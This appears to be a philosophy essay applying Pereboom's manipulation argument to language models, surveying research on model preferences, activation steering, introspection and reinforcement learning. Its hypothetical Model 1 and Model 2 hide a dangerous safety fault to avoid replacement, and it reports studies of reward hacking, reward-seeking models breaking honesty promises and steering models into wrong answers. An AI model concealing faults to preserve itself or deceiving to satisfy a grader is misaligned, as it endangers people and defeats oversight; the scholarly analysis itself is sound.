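Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for constant priorities in 23 language models. They drew up 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* came as close as possible to

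Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A wide gap between the averages, relative to the noise, means a reliable preference. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, whereas coin tosses would produce such a cycle in 25%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

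*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) interprets the cycles other researchers have found as a sign that one model can hold several rankings. If so, a good overall fit could hide a mixture of characters.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. The study first replicated the basic finding in seven models, with fitted rankings that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, after being told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models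 could have done better, because entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one.

Plum's selfish reasons affect what he does as well as what he would say on a questionnaire. By that standard, Zhou and Ackerman's models had a rather thin character. The models may have treated the sponsor as part of a writing exercise, but this can't be the whole explanation, since they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models of the time, which they acknowledge might behave differently.

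To meet Frankfurt's condition, a model would need to have some attitude to its own motives and act on the ones it endorsed. Mazeika and colleagues have evidence of preferences about preferences. They asked models to rank futures in which one of their current preferences had reversed, and larger models were more opposed to reversals of strong preferences. But in the same study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. If the denial is sincere, GPT-4o looks more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict than his willing one. But the denial may just be a sentence that training made likely. A better test would be to change a model's stated view of a motive and check whether its behaviour changed too.

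Reasons-responsiveness is easier to test, because one can vary the reasons in the prompt and see whether the choice changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 302 dilemmas and 22 models. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang leader. The researchers spelled out the benefit of breaking the moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned the strangers into the model's "family". They posed each version 60 times. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, the average shifts were similar, at 8 to 12 points, but people reacted most strongly to family ties, while most models reacted most strongly to explicit benefits.

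A model that any extra sentence could sway would show shifts like these too, so tests with irrelevant text are a useful comparison. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories about, for example, a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral questions. In dilemmas with no clear answer, the stories moved the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 points on average, depending on the model. Where one option was plainly right, unpleasant stories made a small Llama model about 30 points less likely to choose it. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right choice by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so most of that drop came from adding any story at all, which looks more like confusion than the effect of a mood. Three of the four models in the main experiments were small, and larger ones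 may be less affected.

People remain agents even though irrelevant things affect their judgments, such as the disgusting smells Pereboom mentions. Some susceptibility therefore can't disqualify a model, but Fischer and Ravizza require a sane overall pattern of responses to reasons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes rewording a story, which should not change the verdict, from adding persuasive considerations, which might reasonably change it. For a test closer to the example of Matilda and her waltz, researchers could strengthen one reason in small steps and check that a model that yields to it at one level also yields at every higher level.

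Fischer and Ravizza's condition is about the process that produces an action, but testing a system with prompts reveals only the result. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* points out that it is unclear how to identify this process in an AI system, or how to tell whether it is sensitive enough to reasons. In a language model, this process could be the whole calculation, some part of it, or the written reasoning that precedes the answer.

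Wallace's condition requires a general capacity to grasp moral demands and act on them. A model would meet it if it could recognise a moral demand in an unfamiliar situation and adjust its conduct without being told to. Zhou and Ackerman's results for harmful causes provide a little evidence of this. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached, though nobody had told the models to hold back. But developers had probably trained models to avoid the causes the researchers picked, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar wrongs. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that some models justified their choices with more advanced moral reasoning than the choices themselves reflected, and that the models' justifications had nearly the same profile across six very different dilemmas. The mismatch wouldn't by itself count against a model under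 Wallace's condition, since people often fail to live up to principles they understand. The similarity of the justifications is more worrying, because someone who grasps what morality demands should notice that different situations call for different considerations.

### Supposing that some model qualifies

The evidence doesn't establish that any current model meets all these conditions, and it doesn't rule out that one could. The four-case argument doesn't depend on whether one does, because Plum is imaginary and Pereboom stipulates that he meets the conditions. One can likewise stipulate that some AI system, now or in the future, meets the compatibilist conditions and every other requirement for deserving blame that both sides accept, including consciousness or intrinsic intentionality if either is required. The question is then whether the system would still deserve blame if people had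 produced its motives by steering, programming or training it.

Someone who agrees with Keshet about language models can consider this question with a different kind of machine in mind. The supposition also has to leave open where the system's abilities came from, because their origins are what vary from one case to the next. *The Specification Trap* (2025) suggests that a system could fit the description of reasons-responsiveness without really being responsive to reasons, if optimising against a fixed reward had produced everything that fits the description. That may be right, but it is a claim about the origins of the system's abilities.

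A stipulation can conflict with the rest of the story, as Demetriou argued about the 2001 version of Case 1. Real engineering methods could create the same conflict. If steering a model destroys its ability to respond to reasons, compatibilists can excuse the model by their own standards.

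## Direct neural manipulation and activation steering

An AI series, Model 1 to Model 4, retells Pereboom's four cases with a trained model in Plum's place. By stipulation, each model meets every requirement for deserving blame that both sides accept, except any that its history or the manipulation itself prevents it from meeting. Suppose Model 1 keeps a company's safety records. It discovers a fault that will injure people, works out that reporting the fault would lead to its own replacement, and decides to hide the fault. Just before it began to reason, engineers altered its internal state to make it give more weight to its own survival, knowing that this would lead it to that decision.

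The engineers would use activation steering. Because this is a real technique, we can check some things about Model 1 that Pereboom has to stipulate about Plum.

### How steering works

As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each word-piece, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. One can think of this list, or *state*, as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in this space. If so, moving a state in the direction for a given concept or trait should make the model's output focus more on that concept or show more of that trait.

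To find such a direction, engineers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, for example prompts that call for selfish answers and prompts that call for generous ones. They record the states at a chosen layer, average them within each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction *v*. Later, when the model is working on some other prompt, they add a multiple of *v* to its state *h* at that layer:

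h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. The remaining layers then process the altered state as usual.

Suppose states had only two numbers. If the selfish prompts average (2, 1) and the generous ones average (0, 1), then *v* is (2, 0). With α = 1.5 the push is (3, 0), so a state of (0.5, 1) becomes (3.5, 1). The second number stays the same because its average is the same for both sets of prompts.

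Adding a direction preserves the differences between states. For example, adding (3, 0) turns (0.5, 1) into (3.5, 1) and (1.5, 1) into (4.5, 1), which are still one unit apart. *Clamping* removes such differences because it fixes a number in the state at a set value. If engineers clamp the first number at 3.5, both states become (3.5, 1), and later layers can no longer respond to the difference between them.

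Clamping usually targets a *feature*, a direction that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder has learned to pick out. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one of Anthropic's models, and on average fewer than 300 features were active at any word-piece. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. For its 2024 demonstration *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic turned up this feature, which made the model's answers focus on the bridge.

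Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a partial clamp called *activation capping*. It acts only when a state falls below a threshold τ along some direction:

h → h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* has length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is how far *h* extends along *v*. If *v* is (1, 0) and τ is 2, a state of (0.5, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a state of (3, 1) is already above the threshold and does not change.

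### Steering a character

The neuroscientists in Case 1 change how selfishly Plum reasons, so the closest experiments are those that steer a model's character traits. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors* for this in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method requires only a plain-language description of a trait. An automated procedure collects the model's states when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and the difference between the two averages is the persona vector. Engineers can add the vector to strengthen the trait or subtract it to suppress the trait. They can also measure how far the model's states extend along the vector without changing the model.

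Lu and colleagues applied similar methods to whole characters. They had three models play 275 roles, recorded the average internal state for each role, and found that the main dimension of variation ran from the models' usual helpful assistant to figures such as ghosts and bards. They then steered the models away from the assistant end at every token. When Qwen 3 32B was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made the other two models write mystical, poetic prose.

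This sort of steering is too drastic for Model 1. Pereboom wants Plum to meet Hume's condition, so the murder Plum commits has to be in character. A push that turns an assistant into a mystic replaces its character, and a compatibilist could excuse the model for that reason alone. Model 1 must already have the trait that the engineers strengthen, just as Plum is often selfish without manipulation.

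### How hard engineers can push

Increasing the steering strength α brings out a trait more, but eventually ruins the text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested a range of strengths at two layers, discarded any setting whose average coherence score fell below 75, and chose the remaining setting that brought out the trait most. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a usable range for five of its seven targets, in which the intended effect grew while the text stayed fluent.

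Steering can badly degrade a model's output. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the same behaviour in the prompt. Relevance to the topic fell from around 80 to 44.0. Steering worked best on internal dispositions such as personality traits, which is the kind of steering Model 1 requires, and worst on imitating public figures. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text broke down sooner and more steeply when researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. A standard test of instruction-following missed the early stages of the breakdown, so a steered model can pass such a test and still be impaired.

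The engineers must therefore guarantee Model 1's decision without disrupting the reasoning that leads to it. Pereboom avoids this problem with Plum by stipulating that the button press guarantees the decision and leaves his agency intact. An engineer could look for the smallest α that changes the model's decision, but it might be larger than the α at which the model stops responding properly to reasons. Model 1 would then resemble a delirious man, and every compatibilist would excuse it. Coherence scores can't settle whether this happens, because a model could write clear sentences while ignoring every reason against what it is doing. A better test would be to keep the steering on, strengthen the reasons for reporting the fault, and see whether the model ever reports it.

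### One push or constant control

In the 2014 version of Case 1, the neuroscientists press a button once, before Plum starts deliberating. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, intervene similarly. They add a vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, and then let the model answer. Every later token can draw on the altered state, so the intervention has lasting effects, but the engineers do nothing further.

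The neuroscientists in the 2001 version control Plum from moment to moment. Steering at every word-piece, as Lu and colleagues did, is closer to this, but a steering vector only changes states that the model has computed for itself, whereas Pereboom's neuroscientists directly produce Plum's every state. To match the 2001 version literally, engineers would have to overwrite every activation, at every layer and word-piece. The weights would then make no difference, and the model would do little more than display the engineers' text.

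With ordinary steering, how much the rest of the model does with the altered state is an empirical question. Two groups of experiments bear on it. One tests whether a model can report that somebody has tampered with it, and the other tests whether it can get back to its task while the tampering continues.

### Can a model tell?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey obtained a vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's state when asked to talk about the word and subtracting its average state for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, injected one of the vectors or none, and asked whether it detected anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, both reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection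 layer and strength. It had to report the injection before writing the word, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

To test whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. He found no increase in yes answers. The model usually did not report weak injections, and strong ones produced what he calls "brain damage", in which the concept takes over the reply. Under a strong injection of "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

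*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how detection works in open models. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress features in later layers that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This mechanism was absent after pretraining and appeared with preference-based post-training. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised one model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

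A model's denial that its activations were changed is weak evidence that nothing inside it detected the change. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of detection in the inner layers of a model that nearly always denied any injection. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

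Plum doesn't know about the neuroscientists, but Fonseca Rivera and Africa's results suggest that knowing about such interference wouldn't enable a model to resist it. They trained seven models to detect steering, and the best reached 95.5% on concepts that weren't in its training. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often than before the training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because strong steering had made the original models write gibberish, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The experiment shows that a system can report interference accurately and still be unable to do anything about it, but it doesn't show that detection causes susceptibility, because the training itself may also have weakened the models.

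Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on Frankfurt's condition that an agent must endorse the motives it acts on. Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If he injected the vector for "bread" where the model read the sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the forced answer had no such effect, so the model's reply depended on its state before the answer.

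Lindsey's experiment involves a single word and no moral choice, but it makes it more believable that Plum could endorse a desire the neuroscientists had strengthened. An intervention that explains a system's output can also lead the system to claim that output as its own.

### Recovering while the steering continues

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain how to do tasks such as organising a closet, while boosting an unrelated feature at every token the models generated. Most answers drifted off topic. But Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five, sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again.

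In one example, the researchers asked the model how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, though one with a stray reference to optics. It restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered trials, and the new attempt was better in 3.8% of all steered trials. The other four models recovered in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

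McKenzie and colleagues found that off-topic text is enough to prompt the model to restart its answer, so the restarts alone do not show that it senses the steering and fights it. They took the beginnings of steered answers and gave them to the same model without steering. Steering made correction harder, since the unsteered model restarted more often and about 95% of its corrections were improvements, compared with about 50% under steering.

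This doesn't fully explain how the model then stays on topic. When the researchers gave the steered model good text to continue from, its continuation scored 30.4 for relevance, up from 8.7 without any. The text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Its corrections may just be a better reminder of the task than other text of the same length, or some internal process may help it stay on topic. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, so those features contribute but can't be the whole explanation.

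Instructing the model to get back on track after going off-topic raised the success rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the instruction may only make the model more likely to produce phrases that announce a restart. Even so, the steered model's behavior depended on what it had read, including its own mistakes, so the vector did not control the whole process. Recovery was most common at steering strengths just high enough to push the model off topic, and much stronger steering produced repetition.

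### Demetriou's dilemma

Demetriou objected to the 2001 version of Case 1 on the grounds that Plum and the neuroscientists can't both control Plum's brain. She calls this the Causal Control Dilemma and supports it by going through the ways both could cause Plum's brain activity.

Plum's own states and the neuroscientists' signals might each be enough to produce his next state. He would then have killed White even without the signals, so there is little reason to excuse him. Alternatively, the neuroscientists might pass signals from one of his states to the next. If they have to pass on whatever they receive, they are just an odd part of his brain, but if they can change the signals as they like, he no longer regulates his own behaviour.

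The remaining possibility is that Plum and the neuroscientists are joint causes, with neither sufficient alone. Steering is a clear example, since the new state is the sum of the model's contribution *h* and the engineers' contribution α*v*. Demetriou thinks joint causation doesn't help Pereboom either. If the neuroscientists don't change Plum's behaviour, the manipulation seems harmless. If they do, Plum "would have done otherwise had only things been left up to him", so he isn't regulating himself.

 

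But an outside influence can change what people do without stopping them from regulating themselves, as Pereboom's comparison with disappointing news illustrates. Demetriou could answer that news reaches people through their senses and understanding, whereas steering bypasses the model's input. That difference may well matter, but it concerns how the influence reaches the agent and doesn't show that only one party can be in control.

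Her stronger argument is that Plum is not an agent, because the neuroscientists suppress the power of his states to cause later ones. This argument applies to a model if engineers overwrite all of its activations, but not if they steer it moderately. In the two-number example, the states (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1) remain different after the push, so whatever made them different can still affect what the model does. McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest that the same is true in practice, since the steered model still responded to instructions and to its own errors.

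Steering also makes control a matter of degree. When α is small, the model's own contribution dominates. As α grows, the steering vector outweighs everything else in the state, until the output hardly depends on the prompt. Demetriou's dilemma fits the two extremes, but Pereboom needs only one strength in between at which the engineers determine the decision and the model still reasons its way to it. The experiments make it plausible that such a strength exists for some decisions, though nobody in these studies steered a model into a considered moral choice. If it exists, Case 1 is causally coherent, and a compatibilist has to find some other fault with it or hold Model 1 responsible.

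### Buckareff's objection

Buckareff criticizes the 2014 version, in which Plum's thoughts clearly do cause one another. He relies on the causal theory of action, which says that something we do is an intentional action only if our reasons or intentions cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson's example of the wrong way is a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. The climber's desire causes the man to fall, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally.

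Philosophers call this *causal deviance*. According to Buckareff, it also occurs when the path from an agent's intention to the result runs through the intentions of a second agent who has the power to guarantee that result. He requires an agent to start the process, by forming an intention in response to reasons, and then to guide it to its end. Plum starts it, because he sets out to make up his mind about White. But Buckareff thinks the neuroscientists guide it, because they ensure that Plum weighs his reasons in the way that suits them. The argument doesn't depend on determinism, since he thinks the decision would not be Plum's even if the button press only made it more likely.

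Buckareff also rejects the comparison with disappointing news, such as a fan hearing that his team has lost. He argues that nobody arranges the defeat to produce a particular decision, and that the fan responds to it as a feature of his surroundings.

The engineers probably do not guide Model 1 in the relevant sense, though. Guidance normally involves monitoring progress and making corrections. Buckareff writes that any feedback in Case 1 ultimately returns to the neuroscientists, but after a single push they have nothing left to do. Even in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, where the steering continued throughout, the vector did not adapt to the model's answers. When the model corrected its course, the correction came from its own processing of what it had written.

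Buckareff can reply that the engineers didn't need to monitor anything, because they chose the push knowing where it would lead. But suppose a hardware fault happened to add exactly the same vector at the same moment. No second agent's intention would be involved, so the deviance he describes would be absent, and the model would seem to have made a decision. He would then have to say that it made no decision in the steered run, although every number in the model from the push onwards is the same in both runs. He might accept this, since he classifies causal processes by the powers that take part in them, and the engineers' powers take part only in the steered run. But anyone who thinks that whether a system decides depends on how it works will find this hard to accept.

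Buckareff imagines that brain damage has left Plum unable to make decisions and that a reliable implant restores the ability. Plum then decides for himself, because the implant serves his goals and has none of its own. Activation capping looks rather like this implant. Lu and colleagues used it to keep models close to their usual character, which reduced harmful responses to role-play requests by nearly 60% without impairing performance on four benchmarks. But they also chose the cap to get the behaviour they wanted, as the neuroscientists in the four-case argument do. Buckareff's distinction depends on whose goals the device serves, which is hard to apply when developers also gave the model its usual goals.

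### Turning the steering off

Engineers can rerun Model 1 on the same prompt without the vector to see whether it makes the same decision. Pereboom, by contrast, has to stipulate that Plum would have spared White if the neuroscientists had left him alone. Engineers can also repeat the steered run many times and count how often it leads to the decision. Real steering is often unreliable. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's tests on factual questions, the vectors produced the intended wrong answer in only 14% to 33% of trials with models that had no detection training.

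Having an unsteered model for comparison may also distort our judgement. We can easily regard that model as the real one and attribute the steered model's decision to the vector, especially when removing the vector puts everything right. But basic desert depends on what an agent knowingly did, not on how easily someone can stop it from doing the same again. We can correct for this distortion by imagining that the engineers can no longer remove the vector. If Model 1 still seems blameless for its decision, the ease of undoing the manipulation wasn't what excused it.

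How closely steering resembles Case 1 also depends on who the agent is. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, and engineers might steer only one of them. If the agent is the model behind all these conversations, the steering is a brief episode in its existence, as the button press is in Plum's. If the agent exists only within a single conversation and is steered from the first word, it never had an earlier character for the engineers to interfere with. It would be more like an agent whom somebody made selfish from the beginning than like Plum in Case 1.

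## Programming from the start and built-in objectives

In Case 2, neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, and decades later he decides to kill White. Model 2, the counterpart in the AI series, keeps the same safety records as Model 1 and hides the same fault to avoid replacement. Nobody steers it, but its developers gave it a strong concern for its own survival when they built it. They intended it to one day face circumstances that would lead it to hide a fault like this.

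People apply this case to machines more readily than Pereboom's other three, because many already believe that a machine can't deserve blame for doing what somebody programmed it to do. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, and separately Simon Courtenage, have turned that belief into philosophical arguments.

### Hakli and Mäkelä's argument

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually name something robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) point out that engineers can always reply that they will build the missing feature into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that robots could have consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values and keep the ones that reasons best support. They argue that these robots would still not be responsible,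 because of how they got their capacities. Unlike Keshet's argument, this one applies to Model 2 even if we stipulate that it has every ability responsibility requires.

Hakli and Mäkelä rely on a story from Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but she values many other things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous, or self-governing, and that Beth isn't. Since the two women are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect, the difference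 must lie in their histories.

Unlike Beth, a new robot has no values for brainwashers to erase. But Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain attitudes already in place. The devil doesn't bypass the agent's control over her own mind, because she had no such control before she existed. Mele still thinks it reasonable to call these attitudes compelled if they are *practically unsheddable*, meaning that the agent's psychology prevents her from voluntarily bringing about conditions in which she could get rid of or greatly weaken them. On Mele's account, an agent doesn't authentically hold a compelled attitude unless she arranged the compulsion herself, as a smoker might by asking a hypnotist for a lasting disgust at cigarettes.

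Hakli and Mäkelä contend that robots necessarily have attitudes like those of the devil's creature. Their example is a *reward function*, a rule that scores what a learning system does. The argument runs as follows:

1. A robot needs some objective in order to do anything, including learning.
2. However much a robot learns, engineers must therefore have programmed at least one objective into it, such as a reward function.
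3. If we explain the robot's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, this objective counts as one of its desires.
4. The robot can't shed this desire and didn't arrange to have it, so the desire is compelled.
5. A compelled desire undermines the robot's responsibility for actions rooted in it.

The argument applies even if the robot's behaviour surprises its designers, because behaviour it learned in pursuit of the programmed objective is still rooted in a compelled desire. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä also reject the suggestion that a robot could be partly responsible for what it does in a team with humans. They argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either.

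### "Humans are programmed too"

An obvious reply is that genes, upbringing and circumstances program human beings too. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside factors may determine a person's character, but they think the kind of determination matters. They describe a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he starts to feel uncomfortable, examines his values, abandons nearly all of them and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä don't think a robot could shed its programmed objective in this way.

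This is a soft-line reply to Pereboom, since it excuses the programmed agent and holds ordinary people responsible. But Hakli and Mäkelä also accept Mele's view that the source of a compulsion need not be an agent. Natural selection could therefore compel attitudes, just as engineers can, and it seems to have given us some that we can't shed, such as our aversion to pain. The mercenary didn't choose to be someone who would eventually be disturbed by bloodshed, and he may be as unable to change this as a robot is to change its reward function.

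If an agent isn't responsible for an action rooted in even one attitude it can't shed, then the mercenary isn't responsible for his reform, and Hakli and Mäkelä have come close to Pereboom's conclusion. They could avoid this by asking only whether the agent could have shed the particular values it acted on. But then a robot that could revise every value except its basic objective might also be responsible for its actions.

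Mele's condition doesn't clearly separate Plum in Case 2 from Plum in Case 4 either. Pereboom's neuroscientists make Plum selfish often but not always, and the story leaves open whether he could reform himself as the mercenary did. If he could, his selfishness is sheddable, and Mele's condition gives us no reason to excuse him. If he couldn't, Pereboom can stipulate that the ordinary Plum of Case 4 couldn't either.

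### Design as covert control

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares intelligent machines to companies. People create both to achieve goals, and we blame and boycott a company that poisons a river. He asks why we shouldn't treat an intelligent machine the same way.

His answer depends on the difference between limiting what someone can do and controlling what they want to do. Suppose X wants Z to suffer, and secretly ensures that Y can do only things that harm Z. If Y steals Z's identity because he wants to, Y can still be responsible. But if X tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of leaving Z alone, Y isn't responsible. Robert Kane uses the term *covert nonconstraining control* for manipulating people into wanting to do exactly what their controllers want them to do.

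Courtenage thinks that design has the same effect on a machine. Its creators specify its goal and how to achieve it, and they have to shape its choices if they want any assurance that it will succeed. The machine could rewrite its own code, but it would have to judge the changes by standards that came from the original design. Courtenage doesn't think randomness would free it either.

Companies are also designed, through their charters and policies. Courtenage exempts them from the manipulation argument because their human members have wills that the founders didn't design. For example, a board can adopt an environmental policy because its members care about the environment. He thinks manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and a company's members prevent its design from controlling it completely.

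Pereboom would reply that this exemption assumes the board members have the freedom that responsibility requires. In the 2014 version of Case 1, the neuroscientists boost Plum's selfishness once and leave the rest of his mind alone, and Pereboom still expects us to excuse Plum. Someone who agrees with Pereboom about that case can't also accept Courtenage's rule about total manipulation.

Courtenage's main concession is that a machine might be responsible for its actions if its design influences it weakly enough. He imagines a robot whose general goal is to make people happy by being happy itself. Its designers give it a broad definition of happiness and let it learn the rest from happy people. If their influence falls below some threshold, the robot might be free enough to deserve blame. He adapts the idea from Garnett, who argues that people can act freely when others influence them, as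 long as the influence leaves them enough freedom to live a decent life. Courtenage doesn't say where the threshold for machines is or how to measure a design's influence. But he assumes that the designs of present machines tie them tightly to specific goals, and whether this is true of a language model depends on what training puts into it.

### What a reward does during training

Hakli and Mäkelä's claim about objectives fits some machines well. A chess program that searches for the highest-scoring move uses its scoring rule every time it plays, and couldn't choose a move without it. A language model isn't built that way. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a *grader* (usually separate software) scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable.

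In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) had a model answer each prompt 16 times per training step. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers succeed and score 1, while the others score 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the training program raises the probability of each successful answer with a strength of 0.75, the amount by which it beat the average, and lowers the probability of each failed answer with a strength of 0.25. The score determines how the weights change, but the model doesn't need to receive it as input. After training, the developers can remove the grader and the model will still answer questions.

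A finished model therefore doesn't need a reward function in order to act. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the weights still encode the objective as something the model wants. Sometimes they may, but high reward during training doesn't guarantee it. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead. If we ascribe a desire to this agent, it should be a desire to run to the right. The reward function explains how the agent acquired that desire but doesn't describe it.

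Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward hacking* from *reward-seeking*, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high score by doing something the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means working out what would score highly and acting on it. A boat in a racing game that learns to score points by spinning in circles is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, since it has no concept of reward. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking, for instance if it decides not to cheat on a programming test because it expects the grader to notice.

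Training can also spread traits that the grader doesn't reward at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a single update, one can write it as

ΔT = Cov(T, w)

where T is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which the update multiplies that attempt's probability. The covariance measures how far the two go together, and ΔT is the resulting change in how common the trait is. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its attempts, and an update makes those attempts 1.5 times as probable. Since w always averages 1, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, and flattery rises from 20% to 30%. The update might have favoured these attempts only because they also contained better answers.

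In the simulations, reward depended on the quality of an attempt, so traits that tended to accompany good attempts became more common and those that tended to accompany poor ones became rarer. A trait that never appeared couldn't spread, even if it would have accompanied good attempts. Developers who want to instil a motive through reinforcement learning therefore need the model to show some sign of it first, whereas Pereboom's neuroscientists can program whatever they like.

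### Models that seek reward

Some models seem to acquire something like the desire that Hakli and Mäkelä describe. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves the same way as one that tries to do what its developers intend, so the desire is hard to detect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed about their graders.

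Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. If each copy does what the grader prefers in its own documents, the model's behaviour follows the grader's preferences rather than the other party's. The parties had to disagree because, when the researchers had described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it.

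Højmark and colleagues used this method on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the models' leanings changed comparatively little over the run.

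These results support Hakli and Mäkelä to some extent, since reinforcement learning apparently strengthened a tendency to pursue reward. But the tendency looks more like an acquired motive than a built-in one, because the early version showed much less of it. It also depends on what the model believes the grader wants, which may differ from what the grader scores. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it.

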